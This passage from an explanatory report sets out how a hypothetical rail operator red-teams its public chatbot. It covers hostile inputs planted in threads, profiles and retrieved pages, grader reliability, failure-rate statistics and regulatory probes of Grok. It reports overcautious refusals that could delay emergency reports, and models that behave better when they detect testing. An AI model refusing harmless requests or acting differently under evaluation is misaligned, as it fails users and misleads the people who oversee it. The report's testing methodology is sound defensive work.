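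MLCommons, an industry non-profit that develops tests for AI, uses a similar layout in its safety benchmark AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes acceptable and unacceptable replies for 12 kinds of hazard, including hate, defamation and violent crime. An operator can borrow these definitions, but some are too lenient for a bot that posts in public. AILuminate accepts false and damaging statements about anyone who died at least 25 years ago, so a false accusation against a fan who died at Hillsborough in 1989 would pass. It also lets characters in a story say things the chatbot must not say itself. Marram makes no such exception, because a cropped screenshot won't show that the bot was telling a story.

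The company sets its limits before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It accepts no failures for danger and personal data, where one post could get somebody hurt. For each of the other four kinds of harm, it accepts forbidden replies in at most 1% of hostile tests. The bot may refuse at most 5% of harmless requests overall, and at most 10% in any category.

### Attackers and the text they control

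Marram expects attackers to include pranksters who want a funny screenshot, scammers who want the bot to post a link under the company's name, and campaigners who want it to endorse a claim about a politician. An angry passenger might also provoke the bot without planning to. These motives lead to different tests. A prankster will accept any rude sentence and may try a hundred times. A scammer needs one particular link in a reply that looks ordinary, so the attack will probably be polite.

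To find the channels, an engineer asks the bot an ordinary question, prints the full context and marks who could have written each part. Marram's engineer finds five:

- the passenger's message
- earlier posts in the thread
- the passenger's display name and profile
- web pages and posts that the bot retrieves
- the company's service feed, which includes notes typed by station staff

Staff are unlikely to attack the bot, but they can make a typing error or paste a passenger's name into a note.

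Six kinds of harm, five channels and two languages make 60 combinations. Testers who go through all of them write cases they would otherwise overlook, such as a false accusation in a profile, like the one Grok repeated in August 2026. Marram writes ten cases for each combination, for 600 conversations in total. Eight of each ten include an attempt to cause the harm, and the other two are harmless requests on a similar subject.

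Marram runs every conversation five times because the bot's replies can vary. If a conversation goes wrong in 20% of runs on average, five runs have a 67% chance of revealing the problem at least once. The full test has 3,000 runs, of which 2,400 are hostile and 600 are harmless.

### Three sources of test inputs

A fixed benchmark is a published set of inputs with a standard way of scoring the replies. An operator can use it to compare two models or successive versions of its bot. But it contains nothing about Marram's trains, and developers may have trained their models on it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) warns that the adversarial approach behind such datasets often sidelines other harms, such as how models treat dialects and non-Western ideas.

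Translating a benchmark only partly solves the language problem. MLCommons' main suppliers used machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture for their Hindi prompts, so the organisation also commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Marram similarly asks Welsh speakers to write new cases, since a Welsh insult may have no English equivalent.

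A language model can write far more test inputs than people can. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A classifier judged 3.7% of the replies offensive, more than 18,000 in total. The researchers then rewarded the attacking model for causing offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but its questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible", usually to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

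Newer attackers can have the same problem. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, note that models which learn by trial and error tend to find a narrow range of successful attacks. Their method rewards variety as well as success. An operator using a simpler tool can group similar failures and count the groups, so a thousand versions of one question count as one weakness.

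Human testers can draw on their knowledge of local events and of how people speak, but they also repeat themselves. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 people. About 50 of these people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some just changed a word or two in a template. In their own informal testing, the researchers found a type of attack missing from the collection, in which the user asked the model to play a malicious character.

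People and programs also tend to find different failures. In an older set of questions written by human attackers, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% in the first set that Perez and colleagues generated. The generated set was therefore better at showing how the chatbot could offend someone who had asked an innocent question. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks generally did better on challenges that required systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that required creativity.

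Of the eight hostile cases in each combination, Marram adapts two from public benchmarks, has a model write three and asks people to write the other three. Its human testers include station staff, who know what passengers write when the last train is late. Because the work can be unpleasant, the company warns testers about the material and lets them choose topics they can tolerate, as Ganguli and colleagues did.

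The 600 conversations don't change in response to the bot's replies, so they can't replace an adaptive attacker. In an early study described by Ghosh and colleagues, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision. Marram therefore also gives a group of testers two days to attack the bot freely. It turns each successful attack into a new test case but reports those cases separately, so the results for the original 600 stay comparable.

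### Tests for public use

Some of Marram's cases would make little sense for a private assistant.

**Hostile threads.** Testers ask the same polite question about the 8:15 train in three threads. One thread is calm, one contains three insulting posts, and one contains the same insults plus a rude reply from the bot itself. If the bot answers politely only in the calm thread, it is copying the tone around it. The third thread is included because Perez and colleagues found that offensive replies led to more offensive replies in conversations between two models. They recommend ending such conversations as early as possible.

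**Several users at once.** One tester claims in a thread that the company has promised everyone a free ticket, and another asks how to get one. The bot should check the offer before confirming it. In a second test, dozens of accounts write at the same moment, each about a different journey and booking, and testers check that no reply contains details from somebody else's message. A tester can also pretend to be a Marram employee to see whether the bot gives that account, or the whole thread, information meant for staff.

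**Quotation out of context.** A grader reads each reply without the request, then reads each sentence alone. Suppose a user asks whether a driver was drunk, and the bot answers, "The driver of the 8:15 was drunk, according to one post. We have no evidence of this." Anyone can crop out the second sentence. The bot should say that it has no evidence for the claim, without repeating the accusation. A full sentence is a reasonable unit to grade, but a grader can't require every smaller fragment to be harmless, because somebody can always cut out a single word.

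**Misleading claims about real people.** Marram needs to be tested with both invented and real names. A false story about an invented guard shows whether the bot repeats whatever it retrieves. Testers also need to ask about real public figures, such as the transport minister, to find out whether the model makes false claims it didn't retrieve. They keep those replies private because publishing them would spread any false claims they contain.

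**Harmless requests.** These cases check for over-refusal. Of the versions Ganguli and colleagues tested, the hardest to attack tended to be evasive. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a collection of five benchmarks, includes XSTest, a published test for over-refusal. In two of Marram's own cases, the bot should answer a passenger who says the delays are killing her and a father who wants to report children on the tracks.

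### Running the whole application

Marram tests a complete copy of its bot on a private page, with the same system prompt, search, filter and posting software that it plans to use in public. Testing only the model would miss faults in how the software assembles the context, such as putting a display name among the operator's instructions. It would also count mistakes that the filter would have caught.

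The system prompt in particular needs testing under attack. Ganguli and colleagues found that a model prompted with helpful and harmless examples was about as easy to attack as one without the prompt. Their earlier work with a fixed set of inputs had suggested that the same prompt reduced toxic replies.

The testers save copies of web pages and add the planted text to those copies, so that no false claims reach the real web. For each run, the software logs the full context, the model version, the reply and the filter's decision. These records let an engineer repeat a failure and see which part of the system allowed it. During one run, a staff member uses the off switch without warning the engineers, and the team measures how long the bot keeps posting afterward.

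### Grading the replies

The choice of grader can change a test's result as much as a repair to the chatbot does. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated graders the same replies from two small models made by Meta. For the newer model's 520 replies, the attack success rate was 1.9% with one grader and 7.7% with another. A human labelled 5.0% of those replies as successes.

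The two graders also disagreed about which model was safer, although the human labels showed little difference between the models. The grader with the low figure missed 16 of the 26 replies that the human counted as successes, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The grader with the high figure read each reply without the request. It flagged 34 replies that the human passed, nearly all of which seem to have been refusals. Many mentioned bombs or weapons only while declining to help.

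Even one grader can give different failure rates, depending on the cutoff the tester chooses. When a model scored replies from 1 to 5, the failure rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as failures, and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Wan and colleagues advise testers to state what they are trying to measure, check the grader against a small sample labelled by people, and publish the grader's instructions, version and cutoff.

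Comparing the grader with human experts may show that it is right most of the time but not reliable enough to use alone. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used a language model to grade long simulated conversations. The model agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed and disagreed in about one in six.

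Marram's replies are short, so one person can grade a reply in about 20 seconds and all 3,000 in under 17 hours. The company has two people grade every reply, and a third settles disagreements. The graders check what the bot says about trains against the timetable and service records. Their 3,000 decisions can then be used to check an automated grader, which will save time in later tests.

### The first results

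The bot posts 120 forbidden replies in 2,400 hostile runs and refuses 50 of 600 harmless requests. It exceeds the limit for every kind of harm, so Marram doesn't release it.

| Kind of harm | Forbidden replies in 400 hostile runs | Refusals in 100 harmless runs | What Marram changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 14 | 6 | Deletes an instruction to match the passenger's tone |
| False accusations | 22 | 5 | Tells the bot not to discuss named people |
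| False travel information | 46 | 3 | Lets the bot announce cancellations only from the timetable system |
| Encouraging danger | 4 | 31 | Uses fixed replies for questions about people on the tracks |
| Personal data | 2 | 4 | Removes names from staff notes before the bot reads them |
| Scam links and false offers | 32 | 1 | Blocks all links except those to its own website |
| Total | 120 (5.0%) | 50 (8.3%) | |

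Staff also sort the failures by channel to see where they come from. Earlier posts in the thread led to 42 of the 120 forbidden replies, retrieved pages to 38, the service feed to 18, passengers' own messages to 13 and profiles to 9. A tester who had only typed messages to the bot would have missed 107 of them.

Engineers can often tell how to fix a failure from the channel it came through. All 32 failures in the last category were links, most of them from retrieved pages, so ordinary software can block them. Eleven of the 14 abusive replies came in hostile threads. The engineers remove one line of the system prompt at a time, as xAI did after July 2025, and find that the instruction to match the passenger's tone was responsible for the abuse.

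The bot gave few forbidden replies on the subject of encouraging danger, but it refused more requests there than on any other subject. The output filter was blocking almost anything that mentioned people on the tracks, including advice on how to report them. If Marram had tested only hostile requests, this would have looked like one of the bot's safest subjects, yet a refusal here could delay an emergency call.

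### The retest

Marram reruns all 3,000 tests, including those the bot passed, because a repair can damage something that used to work. Dinan and colleagues saw this in their classifier, which they scored on a scale from 0 to 100 that accounts for both missed insults and false alarms. After three rounds of attack and retraining, it scored 67.6 on messages written to fool it, compared with 41.8 for a classifier trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. But its score on an older test of Wikipedia comments fell to 78.0, from 83.3 before the first round.

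| Kind of harm | Second test: forbidden replies | Second test: refusals | Third test: forbidden replies | Third test: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| False accusations | 3 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| False travel information | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Encouraging danger | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Personal data | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Scam links and false offers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 (0.4%) | 34 (5.7%) | 10 (0.4%) | 26 (4.3%) |

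In the second test, the bot meets every limit for forbidden replies but refuses too many harmless requests. The rule against discussing named people is too broad, and the bot now won't say who runs the press office. Marram narrows the rule so that the bot can give a person's job and contact details but can't comment on their conduct. The third test meets all the limits. Two categories have one more forbidden reply than before, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

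Engineers who have studied the failed cases may have fixed only those cases. To check for this, Marram hides two of the eight hostile cases in each combination from the engineers, then compares results on the hidden and visible cases. AILuminate similarly uses 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 confidential for official tests.

The company repeats the tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a data source, even if the change seems minor. DPD blamed a system update for its chatbot's swearing, and *Nothing, Forever* went wrong after its makers switched to a backup model. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, suggests blocking a release automatically if results get worse on the most important types of attack. Marram also applies its original limits, because otherwise a series of updates that each made the bot slightly worse could all get through.

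### Benchmarks, guides and tools

An operator can use AILuminate's existing safety test for part of this work. The test is still at version 1.0 and has more than 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons publishes results for English and French and also lists a Chinese version. Each test item is one prompt and one reply, so the test can't show how a bot behaves in a hostile thread. It covers users who know simple tricks, but not experts who adapt their attacks. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, graders look for a disclaimer and don't check whether the advice is true.

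An "Excellent" grade requires that no more than 0.1% of replies break the rules. Every other grade is relative to a reference based on small, openly available models. A system graded "Good" breaks the rules 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as that reference, so it may still not be safe enough to post in public.

MLCommons has a separate jailbreak benchmark, at draft version 0.5, which tests a model normally and then under known attacks. MLCommons reports that all 39 models tested scored worse under attack than in the normal test, so an operator choosing a model should look at both results. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme that would let developers run private tests before release and would summarise official results in a risk label.

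The best-known guides come from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security. In August, OWASP (2026) updated its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first and misinformation is seventh. No entry is named for hateful or abusive text, so a bot could do well on a test based on the list and still insult users.

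Testers can use version 1.0 of OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* now also offers a *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which divides the work into eight phases. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, includes examples of the documents a test should produce.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile, a guide to managing risk, in July 2024. The profile covers more of Marram's problems than the OWASP list does, because its 12 risks include hateful content and false statements made with confidence. It recommends testing before release and keeping records of incidents, but it contains no test inputs.

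Three free tools can run the tests. Microsoft's PyRIT can carry on a conversation in which an attacking model revises its messages. NVIDIA's Garak scans a system with a library of known attacks. Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, lets testers define their own cases, repeat them and choose a grader. Testers should record the version they use, because updates can add or change attacks and make results hard to compare.

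| Resource | What it gives Marram | What Marram still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate Safety 1.0 | Definitions of harm and a first comparison of models | Threads, Welsh, factual accuracy and adaptive attackers |
| AILuminate Jailbreak 0.5 (draft) | A measure of how much worse a model does under attack | Attacks through profiles, threads and the service feed |
| OWASP's 2026 list | A checklist of security weaknesses | Abuse and other hateful text |
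| OWASP's manual 1.0 | A way to organise the test | Its own rules, limits and cases |
| NIST's profile | A broad list of risks and management tasks | Test inputs and pass limits |
| PyRIT, garak and Inspect | Software to send inputs and score replies | Simulated threads and knowledge of the railway |

The bot's graders can't use any of these to check whether the 8:15 ran. An operator will always have to check claims about its own business. For wider factual questions, Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a public test of AI answers that the charity is building.

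### Release in stages

Once the bot has met its limits, Marram first connects it to real posts without letting it publish. For two weeks, it drafts replies that only staff can see, while staff send the actual answers. This shows how the bot handles real passengers' spelling mistakes, jokes and odd questions, but much less about how it handles attackers. If 0.4% of requests are harassing, the share that Bobek and colleagues found for Grok, 5,000 real requests will include only about 20 harassing ones.

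In the second stage, a member of staff approves each of the bot's replies before it appears in public. In the third, the bot answers simple questions about train times on its own and sends everything else for approval. Eight of the ten forbidden replies in the last test were in Welsh, so Marram keeps human approval for all Welsh replies until it has repaired and retested them. The bot answers every kind of question without approval only in the fourth stage.

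Before each stage, the company writes down which failures would make it return to the previous stage. A single slur or leaked booking is enough, while a wrong platform number leads to a correction and a new test case. Until the fourth stage, the bot replies only when somebody who can switch it off is on duty, so passengers who write overnight get an answer when the first shift starts.

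## What a passed test can and cannot show

Suppose Marram Rail repairs the Welsh failures and repeats its whole test, and the graders find no forbidden replies in the 3,000 runs. The bot could still fail in public, because a fault that affects one reply in 10,000 has a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000 runs.

### The rule of three

A clean test doesn't reveal the bot's failure rate, but it does limit how high that rate is likely to be. Let p be the failure rate, and suppose that the n runs are independent. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time comes from:

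(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When the number of clean runs, n, is large, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

But Marram's 3,000 runs contain only 600 distinct conversations, each run five times. If the bot handles a conversation well once, it will probably do so again, so the repeats are weak evidence of how it would handle a different conversation. If only distinct conversations count, n is 600 and the bound rises to 0.5%.

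The clean test can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or even 0.5%. If the bot later posts 50,000 replies a day, those rates would mean 50 and 250 bad posts a day.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a rough correction for runs that resemble each other. If runs come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are always the same), then n runs count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, Marram's 3,000 runs count as 1,000, and the bound is 0.3%. Conversations about the same harm, in the same channel and language, also resemble each other. If Marram treats the 50 runs for each combination as a group, a correlation of only 0.1 means the 3,000 runs count as about 510.

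Testers should state what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its older model Claude 2, which failed on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received a harmful reply.

### Inputs that the test left out

The estimates of 50 and 250 bad posts hold only if passengers send the same mix of messages as Marram's testers, who made four-fifths of their conversations hostile. If only 0.4% of real requests are hostile, like the share of harassing requests to Grok, the bot will get about 200 hostile requests a day and 49,800 ordinary ones. Marram's 480 hostile conversations put an upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate for hostile requests, or roughly one failure a day. But the company tested only 120 harmless conversations, so the upper bound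 for ordinary requests is 2.5%, or more than 1,200 failures a day. The bot is unlikely to fail that often on simple questions about trains, but this test alone can't rule that out.

Even these bounds apply only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the bot insults anyone who mentions a particular football club, and none of the 600 conversations mentions football. The bot would pass every run, then fail thousands of times on the day of a big match. As Kaur points out, passing a test puts no limit on failures in real use unless the tester has reason to think real inputs resemble the tested ones.

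Kaur compared two popular sets of hostile test prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. The test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary use, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks.

Testers who know a bot well can also overlook how other people will attack it. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) compared teachers' tests of chatbots they had built with what users later wrote. The tests covered 91% of the kinds of use the teachers wanted, but only 26% of the kinds of hostile use. Users often got a bot to give answers it was supposed to withhold, and 92% of these failures happened on bots whose teachers had written instructions forbidding it but hadn't tried to break them. *RICoTA* (2025) found that real users' attempts to manipulate a social chatbot called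 Luda included behaviour that artificial test data doesn't represent well.

Marram can still make a useful claim if it states the limits. It could report that people graded 3,000 replies in 600 conversations, found no forbidden ones, and calculated an upper bound of 0.1% to 0.5% on the failure rate for conversations of the same kind. It should also report how many earlier versions it tested. A bot with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes about one in 20 tests of 3,000 independent runs, so an operator that keeps repeating the test without fixing the bot will eventually pass.

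### How grader errors distort a result

Marram would need about 150,000 independent tests without a failure to show that a bot posting 50,000 replies a day averages no more than one bad post a day. One person grading a reply every 20 seconds would need more than 800 hours to get through them. An operator that wants evidence about rare failures will therefore probably use an automated grader, which also makes mistakes.

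Suppose a bot writes 10,000 replies, of which 10 are harmful. A grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Grader flags the reply | Grader passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |

The grader raises about 109 alarms, and only 9 are real. If Marram reported every alarm as a failure, it would publish a failure rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. The grader wrongly flags only a small share of harmless replies, but these false alarms outnumber the real failures because there are 999 harmless replies for every harmful one.

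The company could subtract the expected false alarms, but a small error in their assumed rate would greatly change the result. If the grader wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless replies and Marram assumes 1%, it will estimate 32 harmful replies when there are 10. Checking the flagged replies by hand works better and takes about 36 minutes, but it doesn't find the harmful reply that the grader passed. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test doubles.

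### How reliably language models grade harmful text

Real graders can raise many more false alarms than the one in this example. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a language model's grades with human labels on 500 replies from models that process audio. The grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies, but it flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave related but harmless information, such as why the request was dangerous. A bot that explains its refusals could therefore score worse than one that refuses in a single sentence.

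A high rate of agreement between graders can also be misleading when failures are rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two language models agreed on whether a reply was harmful 95.2% of the time. Two graders who flagged replies at random, at the same overall rates, would agree about 85% of the time because both would pass nearly everything. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The two models had a kappa of 0.67. The main grader agreed better with people, with a kappa of 0.86.

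Language-model graders are much less accurate in some tests that involve attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such graders against 6,442 human-labeled replies and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. It also found that much of the apparent success of some attacks comes from grader mistakes. One common attack sends many variations of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any reply as harmful. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies and record a false success.

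*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models used as graders are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than bad advice on subjects such as finance. They also gave different grades to translations and paraphrases of the same reply. An automated grader that works on Marram's English abuse cases might therefore do badly on false travel information or on replies in Welsh.

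Better instructions and extra graders can help, but neither removes the problem. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that graders recognised refusals well but overrated the harm in replies that promised a harmful answer and then gave none. One grader was instructed to treat such replies as harmless, yet it still rated them 0.961 on average on a harm scale from 0 to 1. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of only 15 conversations, found that its three graders disagreed mainly where the grading rules were ambiguous. Using several graders can reveal such ambiguities, but someone still has to decide what the rule should be. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), drawing on a Singaporean pilot that tested real applications, advises using language models as graders "with skill and caution".

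### Whether attack success rates are comparable

An operator choosing a model may see one developer report an attack success rate of 1% and another 39%, but both figures could describe the same model. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The first developer reports the share of attempts that succeed, which is 1%. The second makes 50 independent attempts at each goal and reports the share of goals reached at least once, which is about 39%.

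Two tests can differ in what counts as harm, which requests they include, how many attempts they allow and who grades the replies. Any of these differences can change the rate of harmful replies, even if the models are the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons between such tests.

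*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) shows how much the failure rate can depend on how simulated users behave. The researchers used two kinds of simulated driver to test assistants built on six models. Ordinary drivers produced failures in 19.2% of conversations, and drivers following hostile strategies produced failures in 82.7%. The study counted poor conversations in general as failures, so these figures aren't rates of harmful output.

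Operators should compare models or versions only on the same inputs, with the same number of attempts, the same grader and the same definition of failure. They also need enough tests to detect a difference. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 independent prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, the chance is 23%.

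A high attack success rate doesn't necessarily make a test informative. Suppose a team of attackers breaks 90% of unsafe bots and 10% of safe ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe bot as against an unsafe one. If it breaks 90% of unsafe bots but also 85% of safe ones, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a safe bot. Kaur therefore recommends trying a test on a system with known faults. Marram has already done this with its first version, which gave 120 forbidden replies in the same 600 conversations.

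### Consistency on easy questions

A model that succeeds on almost every attempt can still be unreliable if it has to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Google, measured this with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

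The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score required a model to answer each of a family's four questions correctly four times, with no errors in the 16 answers. The five models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five could solve every family at least once in 16 tries, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

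If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right about 61% of the time. The measured scores are higher because errors concentrate on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but made few errors on the other three.

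These results support testing several wordings of the same request and running each one more than once. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reaches a similar conclusion for harmful requests. Marram could also score its tests by family, for example by each combination of harm, channel and language. Its third test had 10 forbidden replies in 2,400 hostile runs, a pass rate of 99.6%. If each of those replies came from a different combination, only 50 of the 60, or 83%, would have passed every run.

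The 86% figure doesn't carry over to safety tests. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made at least one model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Nobody attacked the models, which had no system prompt and answered single questions instead of joining a thread. People answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, but they didn't repeat them or try the variants, so the study has no equivalent figure for people.

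### Attackers and models that respond to tests

A test covers only the attacks its designers knew about, and people keep inventing new ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) followed a filter that the security company Sangfor deployed at the end of March 2026. By June, monitoring had found threats getting past it, and the researchers chose six to study. Three were new ways of disguising a request, and three were harmful subjects the filter's training hadn't covered. A passed test in March couldn't have ruled these out unless its designers had thought of them.

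The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. If a model behaves better during a test than it does otherwise, a clean result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

### Why testing is still worthwhile

Testing is still useful to Marram, even though a perfect result does not rule out 250 bad posts a day. The first test found 120 forbidden replies before any passenger saw them, and many had simple causes, such as a missing check on links. Outside testers can find such faults too. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that the security firm Pen Test Partners found several weaknesses in the customer chatbot of Eurostar, an international train operator, and that Eurostar has since addressed them.

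A clean test is also strong evidence against common failures. Even if only Marram's 600 distinct conversations count, a bot that failed in 1% of such conversations would pass all 600 only about once in 400 tests. Marram therefore has good reason to think that failures on its tested subjects are rarer than one in 100, although the sceptic is right about failures that happen once in 10,000 replies.

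Marram's repeat tests can also catch old faults that return after a change. Deutsch (2026), in *Red teaming conversational AI agents*, describes the same practice at the software company Parloa. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) makes such tests a condition for adopting a new version of a personal assistant. The new version must pass tests based on confirmed past failures, and its highest risk score in any category must not exceed the current version's. If no new version qualifies, the current one stays in use.

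Retesting a repair doesn't show that the rest of the system is sound. *EAIR* (2026) describes repairs to faults in workplace systems made up of several AI agents. Two of the repairs each passed 20 out of 20 new runs, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The researchers then ran new checks across five kinds of risk and found 30 further problems that they hadn't planted.

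Tests can also show progress when every system still fails. For example, the time the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours.

### What monitoring after release adds

Once the bot is in use, Marram can study what passengers write to it. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) examined 1,000 exchanges from one company's chatbots. The bots made errors in 9.4% of replies when one company policy applied to the question, and in 29.0% when several did. Nearly half of the exchanges involved several policies. Testing one policy at a time would have missed the questions the bots most often got wrong. At Marram, such a question might come from a passenger who wants a refund for a delayed train but bought a discounted ticket through another company.

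The operator can't read everything, and a random sample will miss most rare failures, as *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents (2017)* warned. Suppose 50 of Marram's 50,000 daily replies are harmful. If staff read 500 replies at random, which takes nearly three hours, they have a 39% chance of finding at least one harmful reply. If they instead use the grader that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, they will have about 545 flagged replies to check, which takes about three hours and finds 45 of the 50.

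This works only if the grader raises few false alarms. *Lattice* (2026) describes a filter that catches more harmful content by allowing a false alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, a bot with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would generate 10,000 false alarms, which would take more than 55 hours to check at 20 seconds each.

Marram still needs to check some unflagged replies at random, because staff who read only flagged replies never see what the grader misses. If they check 500 unflagged replies a day for 30 days and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.02% on the share of unflagged replies that are harmful, or about 10 a day. Unlike the test before release, these checks cover replies to real passengers' messages, but the bound assumes that those messages and the bot stayed much the same all month. The company should draw the sample from its own logs, since a sample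 of posts still online would have the same survivorship bias as outside studies of Grok.

Monitoring finds most failures after the bot has posted them, so it can't replace testing. But it can help staff switch the bot off sooner, and Marram can turn each confirmed failure into a new test case to try in several wordings.

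## What regulators and courts have examined

Only Grok's operator has the records needed to answer several open questions about the chatbot. Outsiders don't know how many abusive requests Grok refused, what share of the July 2025 posts was provoked by users, or what staff knew before X launched image editing. Regulators and courts, unlike researchers, can order a company to hand over its logs, emails and test results.

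The weight of legal evidence depends on the stage of the case. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which one side sets out its allegations. Lawyers sign the complaint, but usually nobody swears that it is true. DiCello Levitt's *Grok Deepfake Lawsuit City of Baltimore* (2026), a complaint filed in March over Grok's images, includes the standard phrase "information and belief", which lawyers use for claims that their client believes but doesn't know first-hand. Later, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, and witnesses testify under oath.

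A regulator can also demand documents, and normally lets the company respond before making a final decision. Only final decisions and court orders bind the company. Many cases settle first, without a finding. A finding also has limits as evidence, since American civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not.

| Proceeding | Date | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
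|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada ruling, Canada | February 2024 | A chatbot's wrong advice about refunds | Decided against the company |
| Court order, Turkey | July 2025 | Grok's insults to the president | Decided, with a block on some posts |
| Ofcom, United Kingdom | Opened January 12, 2026 | X's duties on illegal content | Under investigation |
| European Commission | Opened January 26, 2026 | X's assessment of Grok's risks | Under investigation |
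| Virginia and Oregon | Filed November 23, 2026 | Weak safeguards and misleading statements | Alleged |
| New Mexico | Filed December 1, 2026 | Weak safeguards and ignored warnings | Alleged |

### The European duty to assess risks before launch

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, against the largest platforms. It began investigating Grok on X a few weeks after Grok published millions of sexualised images. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, including illegal images and gender-based violence. It will also examine whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying the features that had a critical impact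 on those risks.

*European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) traces these duties to Articles 34 and 35 of the act. Article 34 requires a very large platform to assess its risks every year and before it deploys any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The platform has to consider how people might deliberately manipulate its service. Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and these measures can include testing.

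For Grok's image editing, the law would have required roughly these steps:

1. X works out how people could misuse the feature, for example by asking Grok to undress strangers.
2. It judges how likely and how serious each kind of misuse is.
3. It chooses safeguards, such as refusing to edit photographs of other people.
4. It records the assessment and sends it to the Commission.
5. It launches the feature.

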